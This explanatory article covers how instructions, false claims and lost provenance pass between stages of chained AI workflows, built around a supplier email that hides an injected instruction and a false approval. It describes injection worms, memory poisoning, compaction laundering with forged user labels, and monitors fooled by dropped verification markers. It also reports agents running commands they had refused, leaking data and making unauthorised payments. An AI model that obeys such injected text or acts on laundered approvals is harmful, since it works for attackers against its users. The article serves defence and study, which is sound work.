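# Prompt Inheritance in Chained AI Workflows

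## What one stage of an AI workflow hands to the next

Prompt inheritance is the passing of instructions, claims and untrusted text from one AI component to another when the first's output becomes part of the second's prompt. It happens in chained workflows, where a developer splits a task among several components. For example, an email summariser feeds a calendar assistant, or a coding agent sends a helper to search files and then works from the helper's report. A hand-off is the point where one component's output passes to another component, to memory or to a shared file. Inherited context is whatever a component receives from an earlier stage rather than directly from the user or the developer. The receiving component often cannot determine who wrote that text, what the writer wanted, or whether anyone checked it.

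### How text reaches a language model

A large language model works from the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. At each turn of a chat, the application resends the earlier conversation with the new message added, so even a single chat is a short chain in which the model builds on its own earlier output. In a chained workflow, output passes between components that may have different instructions and tools.

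Applications divide this text into messages and give each one a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists five roles in its October 2025 version. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and assistant messages from the model itself. Tool messages contain the responses of programs that the model calls, for instance to fetch a web page or send an email. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the order of authority.

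The application sets the role of each message, and the *Model Spec* describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If a developer pastes one component's summary into the next component's user message as plain text, every imperative sentence in the summary has the authority of a user's request. If the summariser instead runs as a tool that the main agent calls, the same summary comes back as a tool result and has no authority. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends the second arrangement when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

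Roles are also a weaker barrier than they appear. Software converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes them as one sequence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats this mixing of trusted instructions and untrusted data as a fundamental vulnerability. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that current models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection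 risks* quotes its explanation that, for the model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training teaches a model to give weight to role markers, but OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently found ways past explicit markers between instructions and data.

### The running example

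An attacker can exploit this weakness without talking to the system. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user or developer. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* links the problem to the shift from early conversations between one user and one AI agent to today's conversations, which may include content from many sources.

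Security engineers analyse such attacks by looking for a source and a sink, both of which an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* defines a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

Consider a user with two AI components. The summariser reads an inbox and has no other tools. The calendar assistant reads the summary and can create events, invite people and share notes. One day a supplier's email arrives with three sentences in it:

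- (a) an ordinary request to meet on Tuesday at 3 pm;
- (b) an instruction, hidden from a person who opens the email but present in its text, to add an outside address to internal meetings;
- (c) a false statement that a manager has approved sharing the calendar.

The inbox, which contains text from strangers, is the source, and the functions for inviting people and sharing notes are the sinks. No component has access to both, since the summariser reads the emails and the calendar assistant calls the functions. This separation limits the harm, because an instruction that affected only the summariser would at worst spoil a summary. But text from an email can still reach the calendar assistant through the summary. The developer cannot simply block everything that outsiders write, because the user presumably wants the Tuesday meeting in the calendar. The form of the hand-off determines which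 of (a), (b) and (c) the calendar assistant receives, and in what condition.

### Forms of hand-off

Developers use five main forms, often in combination.

| Form | What the next component receives | What tends to drop out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Full transcript | The original messages and tool results, with their roles | Little, unless a filter removes part of it |
| Prose summary | The writer's account of what mattered | Exact wording, authorship, the line between the writer's words and a stranger's |
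| Typed fields | Values for fields that the developer chose in advance | Anything without a field, including reasons and doubts |
| Stored memory | Notes or a summary from earlier work | The conversation behind the notes |
| Shared file | The current state of the work | Who wrote which line and on what basis, unless the file records it |

In the toolkit that OpenAI's *Handoffs* documents, the new agent takes over the conversation and by default receives its entire history. The calendar assistant would then get sentence (b) word for word, but it would at least also get the evidence that the sentence came from an email. Developers can attach a filter, and the toolkit supplies one that removes all tool calls from the history. In the running example, this filter could backfire by deleting the email, which entered as a tool result, while leaving whatever the summariser had written about it.

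Prose summaries are common because they are short. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a system in which a main agent delegates work to subagents, each with its own context window, and receives only their final messages. A subagent may read dozens of files and return a concise report. Anthropic's software scans that report for a few suspicious patterns, such as text that imitates the system's own control tags or the start of a new speaker's turn. It neutralizes or flags any it finds but never removes or rewords the subagent's text. Sentences (b) and (c), written as ordinary office prose, would contain none of these patterns.

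Free text can also lose information when nobody is attacking. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, includes a system whose coordinating agent briefs a coding agent through two free-text fields. In one contract-review task, the coordinator had the name of the data field that held the contract but left it out of the brief. The coding agent guessed at other names, and the finished program never received the contract it was meant to review. Such losses affected 29 of 292 builds and were concentrated in compliance-review builds. In that group, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. The count is a lower bound because it excludes details the coordinator passed on too late.

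The summariser can pass on typed fields instead of a paragraph. It might fill in a day, a time and the name of the person asking, and the calendar assistant would receive nothing else. These fields have a place for the content of sentence (a) but not for (b) or (c). How much protection this gives depends on the fields. OpenAI's illustration of typed data at a hand-off has a single field, a reason for escalating a case, and its type is free text, so it could hold any sentence. A narrow field can also carry hostile data. If there is a field for attendees, the outside address from (b) may appear there as a valid value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt an action through a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

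Stored memory carries work forward in time, sometimes to the same model. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes two versions. In compaction, when a conversation is about to outgrow the window, the application holds back the user's next message and asks the model to summarise everything so far. The summary replaces the history, and the conversation continues. With written memory, the model writes a note in one conversation and the application adds it to the start of the next. A false approval in such a note can persist for months after the email.

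A note can also carry less than its author gained from experience. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared one agent that played eight lives in a small rule-governed world, keeping its whole history, with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and inherited a 300-character note. After eight generations, the chain performed as well as the single agent had after about four lives. The notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. An agent given a correct 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeded, so the length limit was not the obstacle. The agents writing the notes had not yet worked out the rules, and the raw history contained clues that they did not know to pass on. An agent could likewise fail to pass on a suspicious detail in an email if its importance emerges only later.

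Components can pass on their work through shared files. In the agent service documented in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the coordinator and its subagents use one filesystem. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a study in which one model takes over another's unfinished programming task, compares handing over files with and without a full transcript. In one condition, the second model gets the edited files and every earlier message, tool call and result. In the other, it gets the files, the original task and a fixed message telling it to continue. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) proposes something in between for coding agents. A new agent starts from short files on the state of the work, the decisions taken and the open tasks, and can look up selected parts of a complete log. Each recorded decision includes its rationale and sources. This lets the agent trace decisions back to the evidence, but it requires extra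 record-keeping and only helps if the agent checks the records.

### Four things a component can inherit

The word "inherit" covers four different things, and a hand-off can pass on one of them without the others.

Content is the simplest thing one stage hands to the next, such as the details of a meeting with the supplier on Tuesday at 3 pm. Instructions differ from content in their effect on the receiver. If the summariser reports that the email contains a hidden instruction to add an outside address, it hands on useful content, but if it lists adding the address as a task, it hands on the instruction itself. The summariser chooses the few words of framing that determine which of these the next stage receives.

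A stage usually gets its permissions through configuration, not from the text it receives. In the service that OpenAI documents, subagents inherit the tools that the developer has configured for outside services, along with their credentials. An ordinary subagent in Anthropic's system starts without the main agent's conversation, but it has every tool available to subagents unless the developer restricts it. In the running example, sentence (c) grants no permission, since the calendar assistant could already share notes before the email arrived. The false approval gives the assistant a reason to share them. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program with authority is tricked into using it for someone who has none.

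The fourth thing is the standing of a claim, meaning whether anyone has checked it and how far it can be relied on. Sentence (c) is an outsider's unsupported assertion, but when shortened to "calendar sharing approved", it reads like a settled fact. *LaunderBench* (2026) measured this kind of change using claims with weak origins. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, marked 97 of 100 such cases correctly when asked directly. That judgement was often lost when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, and 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching the model's own label to the summary cut that number to 3. A typed record did better still, provided that the earlier stage had judged the origin correctly. Across four inexpensive models, none of 400 weakly supported claims came out as established, while all 384 well-supported ones did.

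A statement can also lose standing as it passes between stages. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) follows findings from a reviewer to a planner to an agent that carries out the plan. In its example, the record still mentions that an approval is missing, but obtaining it before sending is no longer a firm requirement. A summariser that noticed something odd about (c) and wrote that the approval "may need confirming" would have passed on the doubt without the obligation.

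"Prompt inheritance" is a descriptive phrase for all this, not a settled technical term. Researchers have separate names for the parts, many of them borrowed from older work on computer security. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what happened to it on the way. Taint tracking marks content from untrusted sources and anything derived from it. In information-flow control, the wider method, a system labels data, propagates the labels and checks them before it acts. These may include trust labels, which specify how far a piece of content may steer actions. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted content as trusted for a stated purpose. A user who lets suppliers propose meeting times has endorsed sentence (a) for that purpose, but not (b) or (c).

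## How an injected instruction travels from stage to stage

Sentence (b) in the supplier's email is a hidden instruction to add an outside address to internal meetings. It does harm only if the summariser keeps its content and the calendar assistant both treats that content as a request and has a tool that can carry it out.

The summariser may drop (b), which has little to do with Tuesday's meeting, or mention it only as a warning. The developer decides in advance which tools each component has. The calendar assistant can invite people, as (b) requires, but an instruction to delete the inbox could pass through both stages word for word and still fail, because neither component can delete email.

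The chances at each stage multiply. Suppose the summariser lists (b) as a task half the time, and the assistant acts on half of the summaries that list it. The injection then succeeds in one such email out of four.

### Three routes through a hand-off

An outsider's text can reappear in the next prompt. The summary might repeat the injected instruction word for word or reword it as an item in a list of tasks. The reworded version is in some ways worse, because it has lost the odd phrasing and hidden formatting that might have exposed the original, and it now reads like the summariser's own advice.

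Injected text can also change a later stage's decision without being passed on to it. Suppose the summariser labels each sender "internal" or "external", and hidden text in the email leads it to label the supplier "internal". The calendar assistant receives only the wrong label and, following the developer's rules, adds the supplier to internal meetings. Typed fields don't prevent this, since "internal" is a valid value. Attackers already favour this route. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that almost all the injections the email security company Sublime Security was finding in real messages tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. The verdict may be a single word, but a mail system can deliver the message based on it.

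Finally, a component can store the text and use it in a later task. If the summariser keeps notes on suppliers, (b) could enter the notes today and reach the calendar assistant next month, in the summary of a different email. By then nobody is likely to connect the outside address with the supplier's message, so this route is particularly hard to trace in logs.

### The arithmetic of longer chains

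An instruction is more likely to get lost in a longer chain. If each hop from one component to the next preserves the instruction with the same probability p, independently of the other hops, the instruction survives n hops with probability p^n. At p = 0.9, it has about a 59% chance of surviving five hops.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured such rates on OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent with access to chat apps, files and the command line. The attack is a worm, which copies itself from one victim to the next. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat channel to write the attack into its own configuration file. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, so the new victim keeps following the instructions and passes them to other agents it meets.

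The infected agent can write the instructions in a message, share a link to a web page that contains them, or recommend a skill, a package of instructions that agents install. The researchers ran 30 chains of up to five hops for each method. The survival figures in the table come from applying the formula to the researchers' measured rates.

| How the instruction travels | Measured success per hop | Survival over three hops | Survival over five hops |
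| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The model restates it | 0.74 | 41% | 22% |
| Web link | 0.86 | 64% | 47% |
| Copied skill file | 0.96 | 88% | 82% |

An injected instruction weakens as it is restated, because each model rewrites the previous model's version. In the experiments, an instruction that began as a coordinator's directive turned into a suggestion from a peer, and its steps became vaguer. Links and files avoid this problem. A model can easily copy a short link exactly, and every agent that opens it gets the attacker's original page. Software copies a skill file without rewriting it. The tenth agent in the chain therefore reads the same words as the first, although some hops still fail because an agent refuses the instruction or fails to carry it out.

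The form of the hand-off therefore affects whether sentence (b) reaches the calendar assistant. If the summariser attached the supplier's email to its summary, (b) would arrive intact, and any later stage that forwarded the attachment would pass it on unchanged. A link in the summary would help the attacker only if the assistant had a tool for opening web pages.

The formula is only an approximation, because hops are rarely independent. If the text weakens as it travels, late hops are less likely to succeed than early ones. The chains of restated text in *AgentWorm* averaged 3.0 hops, whereas a constant rate of 0.74 with a limit of five would give an average of 2.2. This suggests that the early hops did better than 0.74 and the late ones worse. Shared weaknesses can also make the formula inaccurate. If half of all models always passed an instruction on, the other half never did, and each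 developer used one model throughout a five-hop chain, half the chains would carry the instruction to the end. The formula with p = 0.5 predicts only 3%.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the worm succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would have succeeded in 90% of trials. An attacker can expect to gain from sending more emails, but less than if the attempts were independent.

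The figure of 0.74 also doesn't carry over directly to an email summariser. An infected agent in Zhang and colleagues' tests can argue with its target for up to eight turns and start again twice, and it asks the target to paste back the updated configuration so that it can correct copying errors. An email can't do any of these things. On the other hand, each hop of the worm requires more than repeating a sentence, because the target has to rewrite its own configuration and then infect another agent. The tests also ran on an isolated network, without the ordinary messages of a real channel or people who might notice a strange request. The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop in real use.

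### Documents that carry instructions between assistants

The agents in *AgentWorm* can talk to each other, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether an attack can spread among assistants with no direct connection. It uses 36 simulated settings, half workplaces and half drawn from personal life, such as organising a social gathering. Each setting has 3 to 12 people, and each person has an assistant with private files and memory. One person asks an assistant to write a document, and another person's assistant may later read it.

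The attacker plants instructions in a single document. For the attack to spread, an assistant that reads the document must save the attacker's goal in memory and then write it into a later, unrelated document. When another assistant reads that document and saves the goal, the attack has moved one hop further. The goals range from instilling a false belief about the user's favourite soft drink to repeatedly running software the attacker chooses.

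With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna running every assistant, the planted document infected at least one assistant in 80% of runs. Chains reached a second hop in 57% of runs and a fourth in 24%. On average, 38% of the assistants ended up with the attacker's goal in memory, compared with 98% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran them. Harmful goals, such as secretly copying an outside address on emails, spread less often. When the researchers used only those goals with Luna, the document infected at least one assistant in 56% of runs, and chains reached a fourth hop in 8%.

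The researchers then built three larger settings with 30 assistants each and planted three documents in each. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and the longest chains were eight hops long. A few widely read documents caused much of the spread. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Including the assistants that those 14 went on to infect, the document accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have stopped the spread, because the document stayed in circulation and could infect the same assistant again.

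All these results rely on an outside service. The planted text contains an instruction to send every document the assistant writes to a server the attacker controls. The server inserts a fresh copy of the full attack and returns the document. The assistant therefore has to retain only the goal and the instruction to use the server, because the server repairs any damage to the rest of the wording at every hop. A network rule that restricts assistants to approved servers would block this mechanism.

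The attack is much weaker without the service. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests this separately with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the settings. The planted document infected 21% of assistants, and at least one assistant in 38% of runs. Chains reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. These results are only loosely comparable with the main ones, because the model is different and this test counts only assistants that kept both the goal and the instructions for spreading it.

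Once the attack had infected one assistant, the estimated success rate for each further hop was 0.73. This is almost the same as the 0.74 for restated text in *AgentWorm*, but most of the loss had a different cause. Assistants with the attack in their memory wrote documents without it. This happened in 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. The copies that survived were largely word for word.

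An ordinary summariser that leaves out irrelevant material thus gives some accidental protection, though how much may depend on the kind of document. Chains reached a second hop in 50% of runs set in healthcare operations and 10% of those about personal productivity. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes the difference to the structured briefings common in the healthcare settings, where the attack fitted in naturally. A daily email digest for a calendar assistant is closer to a briefing than to a casual conversation.

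The cost of finding wording that spreads also varied widely between models. In the main study, an automated search against GPT-OSS-120B, an older OpenAI model, needed 109 trial runs and $1.71 in calls to the target model. The search against GPT-5.6 Luna needed 4,002 runs and about $199. The researchers stopped a search against xAI's Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about a fifth of chains were reaching a second hop. They did not try the strongest assistants available. The search seems to cost more against more resistant models, though $199 is a small sum for a serious attacker.

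### Instructions that wait in memory

Even in a short chain, a stored instruction can stay unused through weeks of unrelated work and take effect when the user requests a relevant task. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested an instruction similar to sentence (b) in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*. A user gives an agent some material and asks a question about it. Hidden text in the material contains an instruction to remember a rule. In the calendar version, the rule is to invite a specific outside account whenever the agent creates an event. Other versions leak information through email, shared documents and online forms. In a later session, the user makes an ordinary request, such as scheduling a research discussion.

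The researchers ran the test on OpenClaw and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in place of Anthropic's own. Across all four versions, the agent saved the rule in 74% of trials on OpenClaw and 67% on Claude Code. Once saved, the calendar rule took effect in 87.8% of later sessions on OpenClaw and 96.7% on Claude Code. Multiplying these rates by the calendar version's own save rates gives a rough overall chance of success of 60% on OpenClaw and 77% on Claude Code.

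The email rule was less reliable, taking effect in 38% of later sessions on OpenClaw and 77% on Claude Code. A calendar event may suit this kind of attack because inviting people is a normal part of creating one. In a follow-up with one of the models, a delay of five unrelated tasks did little to weaken the calendar rule, which still worked in 87% of sessions on OpenClaw and 93% on Claude Code.

Agents saved the rule from the hidden text in more than 90% of trials when the material came as plain text, but in only about half when it came as an image. PDFs fell in between. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because plain text goes straight into the task, while an agent usually opens an image or a PDF with a tool and is more likely to treat the result as untrusted. The same concern applies when a developer pastes an email summary into the calendar assistant's user message, since the summary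 also goes straight into the task.

They also tested a defence, a reminder placed before and after the user's request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside sources, and not to take risky actions based on a stored rule unless the user confirmed them. With the reminder, the share of trials in which Claude Code saved the calendar rule fell from 83% to 7% for PDFs, but only from 97% to 84% for plain text. Once the rule was in Claude Code's memory, it took effect in 96.7% of sessions with or without the reminder. A check when a rule is being saved therefore helps more than a later warning. The experiment took place in a simulated workspace, where local files stood in for the calendar and the inbox.

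Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a similar attack on a travel assistant it built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for creating AI agents. When memory is on, the service has a model summarise each session and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

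In the demonstration, the attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link to a web page with hidden text. The text imitates the markers that separate the conversation from the instructions in the summariser's prompt, so the model mistakes part of the page for instructions about what to put in the summary. The user notices nothing because the text targets the summariser and doesn't affect the live conversation. When the user returns several days later to book a trip, the assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker by requesting a web address that contains them.

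The instruction entered as the result of a web request but reached the later session as part of the system instructions, which models tend to follow most closely. Unit 42 left Amazon's optional safeguards off and reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that an instruction can travel this way but not how often it does. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on its Guardrails feature with the policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack and does not consider it a flaw in Bedrock.

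### From demonstrations to real attacks

Researchers have also attacked a finished consumer product. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) demonstrates 14 attacks on assistants powered by Google's Gemini. Schneier (2025) reproduces its abstract in full in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*. The instructions arrive in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some attacks affect only the current conversation, and others poison the assistant's long-term memory. Among other things, they can steal data, stream the user's video without approval and control devices in the home.

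The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They told Google, which introduced dedicated mitigations, and they concluded that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The work also exposes a gap in the running example, because a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is a source as well as a sink. If the calendar assistant reads existing events before it creates new ones, an attacker can reach it without going through the summariser.

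Criminals are experimenting with the same methods. eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the security company Proofpoint found sellers advertising tools for such attacks in July 2026. Some services cost about $150 a month, and some tools target calendar invitations. In October, the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and an AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

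One October campaign closely resembles the supplier's email. Sublime Security published its findings on 26 October, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes them in detail. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and posed as messages from the head of the recipient's company. They contained fake invoices for about $88,000 and offered a discount that was about to expire. Each also used invisible characters to instruct any AI agent reading the inbox to forward the email and its PDF to an accounts-payable address at the same company. An invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox would look more credible than one from a stranger, and it might enter an automated payment process.

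Sublime tested several models on the emails. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified it as an attack and advised reporting the message. The models that included it met the first condition for passing an instruction to another component. Trent names no real agent that forwarded one of the emails and gives no figure for losses. The campaign is evidence that attackers are trying this method, but not that it works. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page advertising the company's own product, says that nobody can yet fully prevent prompt injection.

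Even counting attempts is difficult, because a hidden character in an email is weak evidence of an attack on an AI system. Microsoft (2026) searched email for the same kind of invisible characters to find hidden AI instructions. An early version of the search flagged the emoji for the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain these characters. The improved version found financial phishing that used the characters to get past ordinary spam filters.

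Attacks that copy themselves have also appeared outside academic studies. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 OpenAI report on injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. They emerged while OpenAI was training its models against simulated attacks, and the company saw no effect outside simulated tools. The study also cites a count of 506 posts containing instructions aimed at AI readers, which appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count does not measure how many readers followed the instructions.

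There is some evidence that injected instructions have caused actual losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. Hidden instructions on malicious websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments, and users lost money. The agents read the websites themselves, so the instructions did not have to survive a summary first. The entry is an AI-generated summary of a news report, so its details may be unreliable.

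## How summaries lose the source and standing of a claim

Sentence (c), the false claim that a manager has approved sharing the calendar, contains no instruction. It does harm only if the calendar assistant accepts it as true. Anyone reading the original email would have good reason to doubt it, because an outsider wrote it and nobody has checked it with the manager. Even if a second email repeats the claim, the supplier may be the source of both. A summary can include the claim but omit these reasons for doubt.

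Researchers call the result laundering, because the claim looks more trustworthy after the hand-off than its origin warrants. An attacker can cause this deliberately. Even without an attack, summarisers omit who made a claim, whether anyone checked it and whether several mentions share one origin, because they always have to leave something out.

### Who made the claim

Long-running coding agents risk this loss whenever they compact their history. Before compaction, the harness, which is the program that manages a model's messages and tools, stores each message's role in a separate field that records whether the text came from the user or a tool. To prepare the summary, some harnesses discard these fields and join all the messages into one string, with a plain-text label in front of each to name the speaker. If a web page contains a line that begins with the user's label, the summarising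 model receives a line that looks exactly like one the user typed.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), of the security company Pixee, tested nine coding agents for this weakness. The attack is a single line in a document that the agent reads, such as a setup guide, and it imitates a message in which the user approves a command in advance. Dabirsiaghi ran each agent's own summarising prompt 15 times, five times with each of three frontier models. Five of the agents flatten the conversation into labelled text. Of these, pi, opencode and Aider recorded the approval as the user's own in every summary, OpenHands in 93% and Cline in 87%. The other four agents, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue, keep each message's role as typed data, and none of their summaries attributed the approval to the user. Those summaries often included the approval, but as something the agent had read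 in a document.

The forged label accounts for most of the effect. With pi's prompt, summaries attributed the approval to the user in 87% of trials with the label and 6% without it. The choice of model mattered much less, with rates between 67% and 69% for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu in another test of the same prompt. Summarising again did not correct the error, and the rate on pi stayed at 67% through five successive rounds of compaction.

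A warning in the prompt helps, but most of the errors remain. Gemini CLI's prompt includes a rule against following injected instructions. When Dabirsiaghi used that prompt on flattened conversations, the rule lowered the error rate from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% with Zhipu's. A summariser can obey such a rule and still wrongly record that the user approved something, because making that mistake doesn't require following an injected instruction.

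The proposed fix is a small change to the harness. Before joining the messages, the harness should escape any text in a document that resembles a speaker label, which means altering the text so that it cannot pass for a real label. This should make the attack no more effective than unlabelled text.

Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that runs after the summary. The harness still has the user's original messages, so code can compare them with each statement the summary attributes to the user. If a statement resembles the untrusted text more closely than anything the user wrote, the code marks it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly marked 2% of legitimate statements. A simpler check that required a word-for-word match wrongly marked at least 72% of them, because good summaries paraphrase. The 2% figure comes from only four clean sessions,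 and no attacker tried to evade the check. An attacker who imitated the user's phrasing would probably get past it more often.

An email summariser can have the same flaw if its developer joins the day's emails into one string, with a plain-text header before each. The supplier could then include a line that looks like the start of another email, and (c) would appear to come from the manager.

### From a false approval to an action

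An agent does not always act on a false approval in a summary. Dabirsiaghi tested the whole sequence on pi with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a scripted user. The agent fetched the attacker's setup guide, inspected the recommended command and declined to run it. The user then triggered compaction and asked what came next. In three of six sessions, the agent ran the command it had refused. In five of six comparison sessions, which used the same guide without the forged line, the agent refused again. In the sixth, it ran the command before compaction, so that session did not test the summary's effect.

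In one of the successful attacks, the summary kept every security concern the agent had raised but added that the user had now approved the command. About half the time, though, the agent's refusal stayed in the summary and blocked the attack. To test this protection, Dabirsiaghi built transcripts that combined a thorough refusal with various forgeries. The agent ran the command in only one of 40 trials, even though most summaries still contained the false approval. Real agents do not always explain their refusals so thoroughly.

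The length of the conversation also matters. With short conversations, a fresh agent that received pi's summary ran the command in all five trials. With conversations of about 112,000 and 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five. Opencode, Cline and Aider each had one success in five trials with large windows. This gives a rough success rate of 20–40% for a full context window, based on very few trials.

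The agent ran the command equally often when the user really had given the approval, in five of five trials with a shorter conversation and two of five with a long one, so the lower rate does not mean that the agents noticed the forgery. The approval had become one line in a detailed summary, and the agent was more careful about running downloaded code. In other live tests, an agent accepted the false approval as fact but still refused to run a program that would have stolen passwords. Sharing a calendar looks more routine than either of these actions, so a calendar assistant may be less cautious.

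These tests gave the agent unrestricted use of a command line. By default, Codex runs commands in a restricted environment without network access, which would block this download even if the agent attempted it. The tests also used only OpenAI models to carry out the command. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the poisoned conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, which ended the attack at that stage.

### Summaries that return as user messages

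Typed roles protect the text that goes into the summariser, but the harness must also choose a role for the summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the harness put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. They found the same design in the code of eight other systems, including Gemini CLI and Qwen Code.

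Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code all scored 0% in Dabirsiaghi's test, but the two studies do not conflict. Dabirsiaghi tested whether the summary's wording attributes the approval to the user, while Fei and colleagues examined the role in which the whole summary reaches the next stage. A summary could correctly attribute (c) to the supplier and still arrive with the standing of a user's request.

This matters most when another program relies on the role. Progent, a research tool, reads the user's request, works out which actions it requires and blocks the rest. It normally does this once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it do so for every request, because agents otherwise completed only 12% of later tasks. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering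 the question doesn't require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and allows a transfer to the attacker's account.

An attack can also work without an instruction. In another test, the user had already given the account for a rent payment, and a notice from the attacker gave a different one as plain data. When the user asked the agent to pay the rent, permissions generated from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one method and 59% with another. Permissions generated from the user's own words never allowed this. The frontier models that wrote the summaries usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged a false account number.

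A summary can also give an honest remark authority it lacks. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave two small open-weight models simulated office and coding tasks, with no attacker and an official record of what the models were allowed to do. At a fixed point in each task, the model wrote a summary and a fresh copy continued from it. Chu examined 42 summaries that contained an approval the record contradicted. In 21 of them, the false approval followed a comment from someone who had no power to approve, and in 18 it followed an approval the right person had since withdrawn.

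Such errors were rare, affecting 0.1% of summaries from Qwen3-8B and 1.3% from gpt-oss-20b in one set of new tasks. These are lower bounds, because AI readers examined only the summaries flagged by a rule-based filter. The errors influenced later behaviour. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu decided to pool the first set of results after seeing the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

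The models also invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries. Part of the cause was a vague line in the system prompt about some actions needing approval. A more specific line about where such requirements come from reduced invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. The models still asked for approval about as often as before when the record required it.

### Whether anyone checked it

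A summary can obscure whether anyone has checked a claim, even if the claim's source is clear. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case in Claude Code that involved no outsider. The system stopped a command that ran too long, and the compaction summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions accepted the result without checking it.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how accidentally losing this status affects decisions. The study used monitors, models that approve or refuse another agent's actions. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that are acceptable only with genuine approval, such as giving a contractor access to an internal dashboard, and 16 harmless ones. The monitors saw each action with four versions of a note. The table shows how often two of the monitors approved the risky actions.

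| Condition | What the note contains | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No claim | Nothing about authorisation | 24% | 75% |
| Marker visible | A planning agent's claim that the action is authorised, marked as unverified | 5% | 9% |
| Marker lost | The bare claim that the action is authorised | 60% | 98% |
| Explicitly verified | The claim, marked as verified | 61% | 98% |

Without the marker, both monitors treated the claim almost exactly like a verified one. Other monitors ignored the marker even when it was present. Mistral-7B, for example, approved all the risky actions even when the note marked the claim as unverified, so losing the marker made no difference.

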